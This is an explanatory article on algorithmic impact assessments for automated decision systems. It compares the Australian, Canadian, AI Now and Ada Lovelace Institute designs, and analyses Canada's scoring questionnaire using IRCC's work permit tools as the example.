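# Algorithmic impact assessments for AI systems: contents, structure, and their use in ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU AI Act

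## What an algorithmic impact assessment is and where it came from

An algorithmic impact assessment is a study of how an automated decision system may affect people. An organisation carries it out before using the system and keeps it up to date afterwards. An automated decision system is software that makes an administrative or business decision about people, or helps a person make one. It can be a machine-learning model that predicts which benefit claims contain errors, or a short list of fixed rules that sorts applications into piles. The assessment results in a written report on whom the system could harm or help, how much, and what the organisation will do about the harm.

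Selbst, in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, gives the assessments two purposes. They require a system's creator to consider social harm before deployment, and they leave documentation that can be used for accountability and for writing better policy. Selbst also identifies a lasting problem. The people who build the system have much of the information and expertise an assessment needs, so a firm keeps considerable practical discretion over its own assessment.

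Algorithmic impact assessments have no single agreed form. *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* (Watkins, Moss and colleagues, 2021) surveyed the proposals and found that the term was used for a range of different procedures, with little evidence on whether any of them worked. Several governments now have their own versions, which follow similar steps.

### The usual steps

A full assessment takes time, so many schemes start with a short screening. Stats NZ, New Zealand's statistics agency, wrote one for other government bodies. Under its *Algorithm impact assessment user guide*, an algorithm needs a full assessment if it is likely to have a "material impact", which roughly means a real and possibly harmful effect on people's rights, opportunities or access to important services. Software that turns handwriting into text needs no full assessment if an archive runs it on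 old documents, but it probably does if it reads application forms for a government service, because applicants whose handwriting it reads badly may lose out. Officials who are unsure go on to the full questionnaire.

The next part of the assessment describes the system and its purpose. Australian officials have to state the problem first, without mentioning AI. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025), a manual for the country's federal agencies, gives the example of an office that receives more public submissions than it can deal with properly. Officials then set out what AI would do about the problem, and which non-AI solutions might be cheaper, safer or more reliable. In the European Law Institute's *Model Rules on Impact Assessment of Algorithmic Decision-Making Systems* (2022), a draft that legislatures can adopt, the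 description also covers the training data and any other systems connected to the one being assessed.

The team then identifies which groups of people the system affects, including those who never use it. For each group, it lists possible benefits and harms. The harms may come from ordinary use, a breakdown or deliberate misuse. The Digital Transformation Agency also wants expected benefits to be supported by either a careful argument or a measure that officials can check once the system is running.

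The next step is to rate the risks. In the Australian tool, officials judge the likelihood and consequence of eight kinds of risk, with consequence ranging from insignificant to severe. A matrix turns the two judgements into a risk level. The highest of the eight levels becomes the rating for the whole use, so a grave risk of discrimination is not averaged with milder ones. When assessors disagree, they use the higher figure. This first result is the inherent risk, with only the agency's standard controls in place. Officials then choose mitigation measures that make a harm less likely, less severe or easier to undo, such as training staff to override wrong outputs or keeping a paper form for people who cannot use the online service. The risk that remains afterwards is the residual risk, which gets its own rating.

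In all three schemes, the organisation that wants the system then decides whether to go ahead. The European Law Institute describes the outcome of an assessment as "a report and not a licence". Its model rules let a supervisory authority act to stop a system that lacks a proper assessment, but give it no such power over a system that was properly assessed with a worrying result. Stats NZ likewise warns agencies that completing the process does not make an algorithm acceptable.

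Because the assessment does not end in a veto, its effect depends largely on who reads the report. Under the model rules, the authority publishes the report online, except for any legitimate secrets, for as long as the system runs and at least a year after. If the system is high-risk, an independent board of experts first audits the report, with access to the source code and data, and the public then has at least 30 days to comment. The authority must give a reasoned final opinion on this feedback. It reviews the system after six months and then every two years, or sooner if unforeseen harm appears. In an emergency, such as an epidemic, it may use the system before assessing it if waiting would be riskier, but must do the assessment immediately afterwards.

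### What it took from older assessments

The idea of studying effects before acting comes from environmental law. Under the US National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, experts examine a proposed development before it can go forward, and opponents can contest the plan in public while there is still time to change it. According to Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability, from the Ground Up*, legislators did not have to master water pollution or lead in soil themselves, because they set up a structure that gave scientists and the communities at risk a role. The comment period in the European model rules works the same way. Reisman, Schultz and colleagues had already proposed an assessment for public agencies, modelled on environmental ones, in their 2018 *Algorithmic Impact Assessments Report*.

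How far to follow the environmental model is disputed. Most schemes regulate the procedure and leave the result open. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), drawing partly on Californian environmental law, proposes a "Human Impact Statement" that would also include a substantive commitment against discrimination. Developers would have to study the system's effect on particular subpopulations and look for reasonable alternatives that discriminate less, for instance by changing what the model predicts.

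The screening step has a precedent in privacy practice. Australian agencies run a short privacy threshold assessment on a project, and only a "high privacy risk project" must have a full privacy impact assessment. In the EU, Article 35 of the General Data Protection Regulation likewise requires a data protection impact assessment only for high-risk uses of personal data. An algorithmic impact assessment does not replace a privacy assessment. Stats NZ tells agencies that they may need both, and the European model rules let an authority reuse the relevant parts of one document in the other.

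Algorithmic impact assessments take their concern with remedy from human rights assessments. In a human rights assessment, a company hires human rights experts to study its business, often once the business is already running, and the process includes a way for people who have been harmed to obtain redress. The company then chooses what changes to make. The European model rules also require the report to cover the possibility of redress for injury or harm that the system causes.

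The older assessments also show how the method can go wrong. Watkins and colleagues, who compared five kinds, describe how consulting firms emerge to handle the paperwork and how companies gradually take over checking themselves. They cite Michael Goldman's study of the World Bank, in which environmental assessments helped make exploitative projects look green. On their account, an assessment is kept reliable by a relationship between the party that builds the system and a "forum", an outside body that can demand changes.

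They also warn that an "impact", the effect that assessors name and rate, can differ from the harm it stands in for, which is the damage a person suffers. For a building project, the effect on a city's tax revenue is far easier to calculate than the effect on a neighbourhood's sense of community, so it is more likely to end up in the report. Software is also hard to assess because its uses spread. Lenders' credit scores now help landlords choose tenants and insurers set premiums, which an assessor looking only at loans would have missed. A review during use can therefore find effects that nobody predicted, although the design is easier to change before use.

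### The ethical questions

Assessors look for harm under a fairly stable set of headings, whatever the questionnaire.

- Fairness: does the system treat some people worse without good reason? A tool that screens job applicants may learn from past hiring decisions to mark down people from certain backgrounds. Assessors also have to say which kind of fairness they mean, because treating similar individuals alike and getting similar results for different groups can conflict.
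- Dignity: an image generator might keep picturing members of one community as criminals. The Australian tool has a separate rating for stereotyping and demeaning portrayals, which can hurt people who have lost no job or benefit.
- Autonomy: a system may make a choice on someone's behalf that the person would rather make. The European questionnaire includes the question whether people have any alternative to the system.
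- Privacy: an agency that collected addresses to send out letters may later want to feed them into a fraud model. Under Australia's privacy principles it would generally need consent or a legal exception.
- Explanation: a family that fails to get a housing benefit needs to know why the answer was no, and which facts counted most. A general account of how the model works will not tell them.
- Means of challenge: the Digital Transformation Agency advises agencies to notify people when AI has materially influenced an action with a legal or otherwise significant effect on them, and to explain how they can contest it. Someone in the agency should be able to answer a court's questions about the system.
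- Effects on groups and society: data about an Indigenous community can expose the community as a whole even if nobody can pick out a single member. The European Law Institute adds elections, public debate and energy use.

The headings can conflict. For example, an agency needs to know people's ethnicity to find out whether a tool gives similar results for different ethnic groups, but privacy law limits what data the agency may collect.

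### How it differs from audits, evaluations and conformity assessments

Several other checks on AI systems produce documents that look like algorithmic impact assessments. They differ in whose risk they measure, when they measure it, and who measures it. Suppose a city plans to use a tool that ranks applicants for public housing.

| Check | What it would measure here | When | By whom |
|---|---|---|---|
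| Algorithmic impact assessment | What happens to applicants, their families and their neighbourhoods if the city uses the tool, above all if it ranks someone wrongly | Before use, then at each review | Usually the city, sometimes with outside experts |
| Model evaluation | How accurately the model performs on test data | During development and after updates | Usually the developer |
| Bias audit | Whether the rankings differ between, say, ethnic groups | Often after release | Outside researchers, a hired auditor or an internal team |
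| Conformity assessment | Whether the product meets the legal requirements for its type | Before it goes on the market | The provider, or for some products an outside body |
| The organisation's own risk assessment | The city's exposure to lawsuits, costs and bad publicity | Whenever its own rules require | Its risk or legal staff |

People often confuse audits with impact assessments, according to two British organisations cited by Watkins and colleagues. The organisations, the Ada Lovelace Institute and DataKind UK, describe the audit as the narrower and better developed of the two. In one well-known audit, the Gender Shades project, researchers tested several companies' commercial facial recognition for differences by race and gender. Audit results and model evaluations are valuable evidence for an impact assessment, but neither covers what a police force, for example, would do with a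 false match, or how the person wrongly matched could clear their name. In the Australian tool, testing is one question in one of twelve sections.

A conformity assessment concerns a product, but the same product can have very different effects depending on who uses it. The European Law Institute's model rules therefore cover a public authority's use of an AI system and are separate from the EU's requirements for making and selling AI.

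Risk to people is harder to separate from risk to the organisation. For example, the top level of the Australian scale for discrimination combines severe harm to marginalised groups with public outrage, possible legal action and a loss of trust in government. These usually occur together, but harm to people who have no lawyer and no access to the press may cause no outrage, and an official who reads the scale literally could rate it too low.

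### The Australian requirement

Canada requires its federal agencies to complete an algorithmic impact assessment when they deploy automated decision systems, and Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires something similar of certain organisations that use high-risk AI. New Zealand lets agencies use as much of its assessment process as they find useful. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of Canada's public register of government AI, notes that an assessment's effectiveness depends on institutional incentives and on how officials carry it out.

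Australia is the latest of these to make the assessment compulsory. The second version of the Digital Transformation Agency's *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* (2025) took effect on 15 December 2025. It applies to non-corporate Commonwealth entities, broadly the federal departments and many agencies, with some exceptions. They have until 15 December 2026 to implement the assessment requirement. For AI already in use but not yet assessed, the deadline is 30 April 2027.

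The duty covers a use of AI that meets any one of five conditions:

- its failure or misuse could cause more than insignificant harm
- it will materially influence administrative decisions
- the public may deal with it directly, or feel significant effects from it, without human review
- its design involves personal, sensitive or security-classified information
- the Digital Transformation Agency has declared it an elevated risk.

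Grammar checkers and similar incidental features stay outside.

The mandatory text is in the Digital Transformation Agency's *AI use case impact assessment*. An agency starts the assessment at the design stage, and must finish it and apply the agreed mitigation measures before deployment. It can use the government's tool or build the tool's provisions into its own process, as long as the resulting risk ratings are no lower. If every risk is low, a senior officer can approve the use after the first four sections. If any risk is medium or higher, the agency must complete the full assessment, change the plan until the risks are low, or abandon it. If the inherent risk is high, a board or senior executive must also oversee the use, the agency must report it to the Digital Transformation Agency once it decides to deploy, and the use must be reviewed at least every twelve months.

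Agencies' preparations for the deadline were uneven. AI Tracker is a site that follows agencies' public statements about AI and summarises the changes with a language model. Its page *Administrative Review Tribunal* records an update of 8 December 2026, one week before the deadline. The tribunal, which reviews government decisions, now requires an impact assessment for new uses within the policy's scope. It still listed its wider work on responsible use as unfinished, and had moved that work's due date from 1 to 15 December. AI Tracker's *Australian Securities and Investments Commission* shows that the financial regulator had built the government's tool into its own process by March. AI Tracker's *Department of Social Services* records that in February most of the policy's requirements were still "in development" at the department, with dates running to December.

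These are the agencies' own descriptions, and outsiders have little to check them against. Each agency must publish a general statement on its use of AI and keep an internal register of the uses in scope. It decides for itself whether to publish details of a particular use, and the Digital Transformation Agency accepts many reasons for withholding them, including national security, fraud risk and a supplier's trade secrets.

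## Two early designs that gave affected people a formal role

Australian agencies assess their own systems and decide how much of the result to publish. Two earlier designs gave a formal role to affected people, those whose lives a system's outputs may change. The AI Now Institute, a research institute in New York, proposed one for US public agencies in 2018. It would have let anyone object, in court if necessary. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British body that studies data and AI, designed the other in 2022 for a planned collection of medical images in the English health service. This design relied on a small paid panel of patients and members of the public, and on a committee that controlled access to the images.

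### The AI Now proposal

When Reisman and colleagues wrote the proposal for AI Now, few US agencies had an explicit duty to disclose which automated systems they used. People found out from journalists or by requesting public records. Students at the University of Maryland requested records from all fifty states about criminal risk assessment software, which estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The answers varied so much that it was hard to compare states, and the students sometimes had to explain to officials what the software was.

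The process starts with a pre-acquisition review, while the agency can still negotiate terms or decide against the system. It also covers systems the agency does not buy. The data company Palantir gave its software to the New Orleans police for free, which made the software less visible to the city council. After reporters uncovered the arrangement, the mayor's office let the contract expire.

During the review the agency makes four disclosures, in this order:

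1. It publishes its definition of an automated decision system.
2. It lists the systems it has or plans, with their purpose, reach, timetable and any internal rules for using them.
3. It assesses each system for inaccuracy, bias and harm to particular communities, and explains how it would deal with them. It talks to those communities at this stage, and has to argue that the system would do them more good than harm.
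4. It presents a plan for giving outside researchers access once the system is running, for example within six months.

The public then comments on the disclosures, one at a time or all together. Reisman and colleagues saw some advantage in settling the definition and the list first. Later rounds could then bring in evidence the agency had overlooked.

Because an agency could collect comments and ignore them, a due process challenge period follows. Reisman and colleagues warn that without oversight, an assessment could become "a checkbox that agencies mark off and forget". If the agency still refuses to fix a problem, members of the public can go to an oversight body or to court. They might complain that the agency left a system off its list, accepted a sweeping claim of trade secrecy from the vendor, or missed a serious concern in its self-assessment. Reisman and colleagues wanted a successful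 challenge to keep a system out of use "when it fails to benefit affected communities". That is a broad ground for a lawsuit, since a judge might have to decide whether a system benefits a community, and the proposal contains no standard for deciding this.

The agency renews the assessment on a regular schedule, perhaps every two years, with new comment and challenge periods. A short update is enough if the system and its surroundings have not changed much.

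Outside researchers have a large role because a person with a complaint sees only one decision. Reisman and colleagues give the example of New York City's "stop and frisk" policing, where an explanation of a single stop would not have revealed that over 80% of the people stopped were Black or Latino men. Many reviews would need only a system's inputs and outputs and a simple account of the algorithm, not the source code. The agency would keep a public log of who had access. Affected communities could suggest researchers they trusted and help choose the questions.

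### Problems that Reisman and colleagues foresaw

The first difficulty is defining the system. A very broad definition would oblige an agency to assess the spell-checker an official runs on meeting notes, while a very narrow one could leave out software that assigns children to schools. Some agencies could start from the definition of profiling in the EU's data protection law, but it concerns predictions about individuals. It doesn't cover police software that predicts only where crime will happen, even though such software can send more patrols to some neighbourhoods than to others. Reisman and colleagues also wanted the "system" to include the people around the software, such as the judges who interpret a risk score.

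Each agency would write a definition of automated decision systems that fits its work, and the public would check it. Even an agency that believes it has no such systems would have to publish a definition. An agency that wants to avoid scrutiny could still start with a narrow definition, so the check works only if someone outside the agency reads it and objects.

Trade secrecy is a similar problem, since vendors can cite it to stop outsiders from examining their products. Reisman and colleagues thought a system's existence, its purpose and the results of the agency's assessment were unlikely to be valuable secrets. At a minimum, they wanted contracts to require vendors to waive trade secrecy claims over testing and any unequal effects on different groups. They hoped vendors would compete to be open. That seems plausible where an agency can choose among several suppliers, but less so where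 only one company sells what it needs.

Some harms are also hard to recognise from outside a community. In Corpus Christi, Texas, residents of a historically Black neighbourhood reached a multi-million-dollar settlement with the Federal Highway Administration. The environmental assessment for a highway had not accounted for how the road would further segregate them. Reisman and colleagues therefore asked agencies to consider harms of representation, where a system reinforces a group's low standing, as well as harms of allocation, such as refusing mortgages to everyone in a postal district. Their example of a representational harm is Google's photo service, which labelled pictures of Black people as gorillas.

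Researchers and communities might end up monitoring government software without pay, while auditors inside an agency might come to share its interests. Reisman and colleagues suggested that legislators fund an independent oversight body or set aside money for outside auditors.

### The design for NHS medical images

The NHS AI Lab, a unit that promoted AI in the English health service, planned a National Medical Imaging Platform that would hold chest X-rays, MRI scans and CT scans from across the country. Companies and researchers could apply to use the images, for instance to train software that finds heart tumours. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Algorithmic impact assessment* (2022) set out a seven-step assessment that every applicant would have to complete. The design drew on published research and 20 interviews, including some with developers who might apply. British law did not require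 such assessments, so the design relied on developers wanting the NHS's data.

In the first step, a "reflexive exercise", the developers examine their own project. They meet for two or three hours and spend another hour or two writing up their answers. They describe a best case, when the system works as designed, and a worst case, when it does not. They note what success would depend on, such as a stable internet connection or training for nurses. For each possible harm, they consider who would suffer it and how important, urgent, difficult to remedy and hard to detect it would be. The Institute deliberately left out an overall risk score. Britain's medical devices regulator already sorts products by their risk to individual patients, and the Institute wanted the exercise to make teams think about society as well.

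In the second step, members of a data access committee reject applications that have careless or incomprehensible answers or that reveal an unacceptable danger to patients or clinicians.

The third step is a workshop with patients and the public. The Lab would recruit a paid panel of 25 to 30 people who reflect the groups that the software could affect, and eight to twelve of them would attend a three-hour session on each project. The developers would explain their system in plain English, answer questions and then mostly listen. The panellists would discuss who might benefit or suffer, group the effects into themes, and vote with sticky dots for those that matter most. An independent expert would help them with technical questions. A rapporteur would write an account of the session, and the panellists would check it.

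In an earlier version, developers would have run these sessions themselves, but the interviews showed that many could not. Someone from a small company wondered why patients would want to talk to the company at all. Developers might also play down what the panel told them, a practice known as "participation washing".

In the fourth step, the developers revise their assessment and plan mitigation measures. The panel has two to four weeks to comment on the plans and can tell the committee whether it finds the system acceptable.

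The committee then decides on access by majority vote. It would have at least eleven members, including social scientists, a computer scientist, a legal expert, two patient representatives and two people from the Lab. Members compare the rapporteur's account with the developers' document. If the two differ significantly, the committee can refuse access or send the developers back to do more work. Under the guidance, members should also consider whether an affected patient would find the mitigation plans reasonable.

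In the sixth step, the Lab publishes the assessment online with the name of a team member who will answer questions. The last step is a review every two years and after any significant change. The committee can make a review a condition of keeping access.

### Whether the NHS used it

The platform did not yet exist when the Ada Lovelace Institute published its design. The Institute's 2021 agreement with the NHS, *MoU for algorithmic impact assessment project*, had laid out steps to follow "if" the Lab set the platform up. The NHS then announced a trial with images it already held. Slides about the Lab's work, published on the public-sector technology news site UKAuthority, give spring 2022 as the start of the trial. NHS England's web page *Governing the use of data for AI* names the National Covid-19 Chest Imaging Database as one of the collections involved.

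In February 2026 that page described the AI programme as completed but still described the assessment as "being trialled", and it gave no results. No completed assessment from the trial appears to be public, so it is unclear whether any developer went through all seven steps or whether a panel ever met.

The Ada Lovelace Institute had warned that the access committee would have no basis in statute and would depend on NHS funding. The government later cut the Lab's total budget from a promised £250 million to £139 million, according to Digital Health News' *DHSC slashes investment in NHS AI Lab by £111m*. It is unknown whether the cut affected the trial.

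AI Now's full procedure had not come into use by then either. In early 2022, the Ada Lovelace Institute knew of only one algorithmic impact assessment in use anywhere, Canada's questionnaire, which agencies fill in about their own systems. Any evaluation of the two designs therefore has to rely mostly on the designs themselves and on scholars' criticisms of such assessments in general.

### Who decides what counts as an impact

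Watkins and colleagues, among them Jacob Metcalf, argue that an assessment constructs the impacts it measures. For example, an assessor of a tool that reads chest scans might count only missed tumours. A patient who spends weeks wrongly believing she has cancer has also suffered harm, but it will appear in the assessment only if somebody has made a category for it. Choosing the categories also involves judging which harms people should have to tolerate, and how much of them.

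The choice of categories affects who has to answer for the system. For Watkins and colleagues, accountability requires a relationship between a system's builder and an outside forum, criteria for judging the impact, and consequences. If the builder chooses the criteria, the forum ends up judging the impact by the builder's own standards.

Both designs are open to this criticism, since the people who want the system write the first draft. Under AI Now's proposal, the agency defines the systems and names the likely harms. Commenters can add others and bring a challenge if the agency ignores them. In the British design, the developers write the first draft, though they use the Institute's template. The panellists can add harms too, but they start from the developers' best and worst cases. They have 25 minutes to group and rank the results, and a severe harm to a small group could easily receive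 few dots in the ranking.

Neither design deals well with harm that several systems cause together. Watkins and colleagues list this among the special difficulties of assessing software. For example, one program might decide how soon a patient gets a scan and another might read it. Each program's assessment could be acceptable even though the delays they cause add up.

### The argument about public participation

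The main argument for involving the public is that affected people know things that officials and developers don't. In the Corpus Christi highway case, officials badly misjudged a neighbourhood, and the Ada Lovelace Institute expects developers who never meet patients to make similar mistakes. Timing also matters, because developers can still change a tool's design if patients object before most of it is built.

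But taking part does not give people control. Watkins and colleagues write that public participation in an assessment "is not synonymous with accountability to the public". A panel that talks to developers for three hours gives them information, and they can do as they like with it unless somebody has the power to refuse. The Ada Lovelace Institute accepts that its workshop might not change a product, and adds that a token exercise can harm participants. Its safeguards are payment, a setting where people can criticise freely, and a requirement that developers respond before a committee.

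Who takes part is another difficulty. An open comment period excludes nobody, but it favours people with free time and some familiarity with government documents. The paid panel reaches people who would never write to an agency, but the Lab recruits them, and its purpose was to speed up the adoption of AI.

Workshops are also expensive. The Institute expected its process to cost more than a data protection impact assessment, mostly because of the panel. The Lab worried about the number of applications and suggested holding workshops only for the projects that most needed them. The Institute advised against selecting projects this way at first, because it would mean guessing what the workshops would find. It thought the committee might be able to choose once it had a record of earlier cases.

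### What firms will do with an assessment

Selbst's *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* is mainly about private companies. Selbst expects them to adapt any duty to their existing priorities, above all making money and avoiding liability. For example, a company's lawyers might have a frank prediction of harm toned down because a future claimant could use it as evidence. Selbst concludes that, in the short term, it will be hard to use assessments to make companies deal with harm early.

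Several people the Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed feared that publication would expose commercial secrets and might encourage teams to write for public relations. Others pointed out that publishing unsuccessful assessments could create liability. The Institute therefore planned, before any firm had filled in the form, not to publish applications that failed at the filter, although the committee could share general lessons from them.

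Selbst still wants assessments, for two reasons. Policymakers can learn from the documentation how companies build systems and where problems arise, even if firms comply only partly. Selbst also thinks that assessments can help change the industry's culture over time, after which firms would need less policing. The first reason seems stronger, since a regulator can learn something even from an evasive document if it has many to compare. The second is a forecast, and neither of these two designs has produced evidence for it. Either benefit does little for people whom a system harms in the meantime.

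The two designs protect against a self-serving assessment in different ways. AI Now's design lets outside researchers test the running system. The British design relies on the rapporteur's account, which would reveal whether a developer had left out the panel's objections, but not a technical weakness that the developer never mentioned to the panel.

### Who could stop a system

| | AI Now | Ada Lovelace Institute |
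|---|---|---|
| Who may object | Any member of the public | The eight to twelve panellists at the project's workshop |
| When | Before the agency acquires the system, and at each renewal | Before the developers get the images |
| Who decides | The agency, then an oversight body or court | The data access committee |
| What a refusal stops | The agency's use of the system | The project's use of NHS images |
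| Source of the power | Legislation, which somebody would first have to pass | The NHS's control of the images |

On paper, AI Now's design gives objectors more power, because any resident could try to stop a system altogether and try again at the next renewal. In practice, suing takes money and a lawyer, and without legislation residents might have no right to sue. The people most likely to be harmed by a welfare or policing system are often the least able to sue, so much would depend on the oversight body, which Reisman and colleagues mention only as an option for legislators.

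The British committee could have started work without a new law, and its refusal would have taken effect at once, but the panellists only advise. The Ada Lovelace Institute conceded that two patient representatives among eleven members might have little influence, and that a committee inside the NHS could come under political pressure. Under the institute's draft rules, the chair refers a decision to an appeals body if the project's leader has grave concerns that it creates unreasonable risk for the project, but the panel has no equivalent right.

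A refusal would also have limited effect, because the developers could look for images elsewhere. The committee decides early, sometimes before there is a product to judge. The Institute thought panellists should ideally meet again before a hospital used the finished system, to say whether it should go ahead, but it did not include that second workshop in its design.

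## Canada's scored questionnaire for automated decisions

Canada's questionnaire was in regular use while AI Now's procedure and the British patient panel were still only proposals. It gives no formal role to the people a system affects. Officials answer questions about their own project, many answers carry points, and the total determines which safeguards the department must adopt.

Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which took effect in April 2019, requires an algorithmic impact assessment. It was issued by the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which writes administrative rules for federal departments. The directive covers any system, tool or statistical model, including systems of fixed rules, that a department uses to make an administrative decision about a client, or a related assessment. An administrative decision is one that an official makes under legal powers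 and that affects someone's rights, privileges or interests. The senior official in charge of the programme, usually an assistant deputy minister, must complete and publish the impact assessment before the system goes into use.

Some systems fall outside the duty to complete an assessment. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), the federal immigration department, gives examples in *Uses of technology across the department*. Its software for distributing study permit applications among officers needs no assessment because it neither makes nor recommends decisions. Its electronic travel authorisation system gives some travellers final approval without an officer, but it has no assessment because IRCC built it before the duty existed.

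### How the score works

As of May 2026, the form has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation measures. The official instructions, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, give the maximum score for each area. The examples below use question wording from the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025).

| Area | Examples of what officials report | Questions | Maximum points |
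|---|---|---|---|
| Project | Public scrutiny, new barriers for people with disabilities | 10 | 22 |
| System | Who built it, whether staff could manage without it | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | Whether it is secret, hard to explain or still learning | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | The field, such as immigration or social assistance | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | Effects on rights, health and income, and how long they last | 20 | 52 |
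| Data | Personal information, number of sources, security classification | 16 | 55 |
| **All risk questions** | | **65** | **169** |
| Consultations | Whom the department consulted, and at what stage | 4 | 10 |
| De-risking and mitigation | Bias tests, audit trails, appeals, privacy safeguards | 37 | 67 |
| **All mitigation questions** | | **41** | **77** |

The risk points add up to the raw impact score. The impact level depends on this score as a percentage of 169. Level I (little or no impact) covers scores up to 25%, Level II (moderate) up to 50%, Level III (high) up to 75% and Level IV (very high) up to 100%.

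An organization can deduct 15% from a tool's raw score for mitigation, but only if it has at least 62 of the 77 mitigation points, just over 80%. For example, a benefits office's tool with a raw score of 90, or 53% of the maximum, is at Level III. The deduction lowers its score to 90 × 0.85 = 76.5 points, or 45%, which is Level II.

The department must then adopt the safeguards for its level. Doing so does not lower the level again; only a new assessment with new information about the project can do that.

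### What each level requires

The table follows the 2023 text of the directive. The deputy head is the department's most senior civil servant, and the Treasury Board is a committee of ministers.

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | At least one qualified expert | At least one qualified expert | At least two qualified experts |
| Human involvement | The system may decide alone | The system may decide alone | A human makes the final decision | A human makes the final decision |
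| Explanation | A general one, published for common results | An individual one with every refusal | An individual one with every refusal | An individual one with every refusal |
| Notice to clients | None | In plain language, wherever the service is offered | The same, plus a published description of the system | The same, plus a published description of the system |
| Approval | None | None | Deputy head | Treasury Board |

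The 15% deduction would move the benefits office from Level III to Level II, so a human would no longer have to make every final decision and the deputy head would no longer have to approve the system. The office would have qualified for the deduction partly through safeguards such as audit trails and an appeals process. These may well reduce harm, but they don't replace a person who looks at the case.

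The Government of Canada amended the directive in June 2025. According to its *Progress on AI in government*, the changes made systems more transparent, gave senior officials more responsibility and strengthened testing and monitoring. The draft amendments, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), still required a human to make the final decision at Levels III and IV. They added a requirement for an assistant deputy minister to approve systems at Levels I and II, and for clients to be notified even at Level I. Departments would also have to record complaints, unexpected effects and each time staff overrode the system.

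Officials complete the form at the start of the design phase, when the result can still influence what they build, and again just before launch. They publish the second version in English and French on the government's open data portal. They review it on a schedule they choose and whenever the system's functions or scope change. The Secretariat recommends more frequent reviews for systems that are at Level III or IV or have many clients. No stage includes a comment period.

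### The assessment of the work permit tools

IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* covers two tools for work permit applications made from inside Canada, one for recent graduates of Canadian institutions and one for work permit extensions. Both tools sort applications by complexity. For routine applications, they also record that the applicant is eligible. An officer then checks admissibility (whether there is a reason, such as a security concern, to keep the person out) and makes the final decision. Officers do a full manual assessment of the remaining applications.

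The tools cannot refuse anyone or recommend a refusal. They use no machine learning, only rules that IRCC's staff wrote.

Canada's *Open Government Portal* lists the assessment's release date as 25 September 2023. IRCC announced the tools one day later, in *Automation tools to improve processing for work permit extensions and PGWPs* (2023), so outsiders had little chance to object before the announcement.

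The tools had a raw score of 52 and a mitigation score of 35, and were rated Level II. IRCC used version 0.10.0 of the form, which had lower maximums than today's. An earlier edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, whose questions match that version, gives the maximums as 126 risk points and 46 mitigation points. The raw score was 41% of its maximum. The mitigation score of 35 points was 76% of its maximum and two points short of the threshold for a deduction, so IRCC got none, though a deduction would not have changed the level.

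The answers about harm are harder to follow. IRCC answered yes to the question whether the stakes of the decisions are very high. It then had to rate the decision's impact on five things:

- rights and freedoms
- equality, dignity, privacy and autonomy
- health and well-being
- economic interests
- the environment.

It chose "little to no impact" every time.

IRCC says the tools can only help an applicant, since officers make all the refusals. That is a reasonable argument about the tools, but the form's questions concern the impact of the decision. A person who is refused a work permit can lose a job and perhaps the right to stay in the country. IRCC seems to have considered the decision when describing the stakes, but only the software when rating the harm.

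Even for the software alone, the argument leaves out the applicants whose cases the tools don't clear. They wait for a manual assessment while others move ahead. IRCC expects officers to have more time for these cases, which would make processing faster for everyone, but it gave no estimate of either group's waiting time. An officer might also treat a "complex" file with more suspicion. IRCC recognised this risk. It trains officers to ignore the sorting, and the user manual describes the categories as purely administrative. Its quality check compares the tools' approvals with what officers would have decided, so it could catch a wrong approval but would not reveal whether officers had become stricter with "complex" files.

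Other answers are correct only if one reads the question narrowly. IRCC got no risk points for secrecy because it answered that the algorithm is not a "(trade) secret". But it wrote elsewhere in the document that the rules "may not be disclosed to the public", to protect the integrity of the immigration system. Applicants can't inspect the rules in either case. IRCC also claimed a mitigation point for having put the data through a Gender-based Analysis Plus, which studies how a policy affects people of different genders, ages, ethnicities and so on. In another answer, it wrote that the tools "will also undergo" such an analysis. These could be two separate studies, but readers can't check because IRCC answered that the first one was not public.

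IRCC consulted academics, immigration lawyers, unions and other governments. Applicants are not on its list.

Level II is also IRCC's usual result. *CIMM* (2023), IRCC's reply to a parliamentary question, lists seven of the department's systems, including the visa triage system, all at Level II. Four of the seven used artificial intelligence. The risks may be similar, since IRCC often leaves refusals to officers. But the list also includes a tool for analysing fraud trends and one for emergency travel from Ukraine, and an applicant cannot learn from the level alone how these systems differ.

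### Adding different harms together

The questionnaire adds all its points into a single total, so a point for a technical feature counts as much as a point for harm. The work permit tools got four points for drawing on several sources of data and four more for connecting to other IT systems. Those eight points were more than the tools got from the five ratings of harm, which came to five points. The data questions produced 22 of the tools' 52 points.

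Much higher harm ratings might not have changed the level. Each harm rating appears to be worth between one and four points, which fits the maximum of 42 for the impact area in version 0.10.0. If so, the tools would have scored 58 points, or 46%, and remained at Level II even if IRCC had rated the effects on both rights and economic interests as "very high". With all five ratings at the maximum, they would have scored 53% and reached Level III.

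The present version has the same weakness. A system with the worst answer to all 20 impact questions would get 52 points for them, or 31% of the maximum. It would need more than 30 further points from the other areas to reach Level III. A system that harmful would probably get many of them, because it is likely to use personal data and attract public scrutiny. But the calculation doesn't guarantee that it would get enough to reach Level III, even though the 2023 directive describes Level IV decisions as often having "irreversible and perpetual" effects.

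The 2024 draft amendments addressed the mismatch by redefining each level in terms of the context and the data as well as the effects on people. The new definitions fit the arithmetic better, but they also make a high level a less specific warning about harm.

In *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* (2024), Kate Kaye of the World Privacy Forum, a privacy research group, reports on interviews with two of the officials responsible for the tool. One of them, Dawn Hall, explained that the government uses a score to tie the strictness of the requirements to a system's risk. The Secretariat sets the points for each question by judging how significant it is compared with the others. Kaye objects that ratings like these can create risks when people misread them, especially if a tool comes with little guidance.

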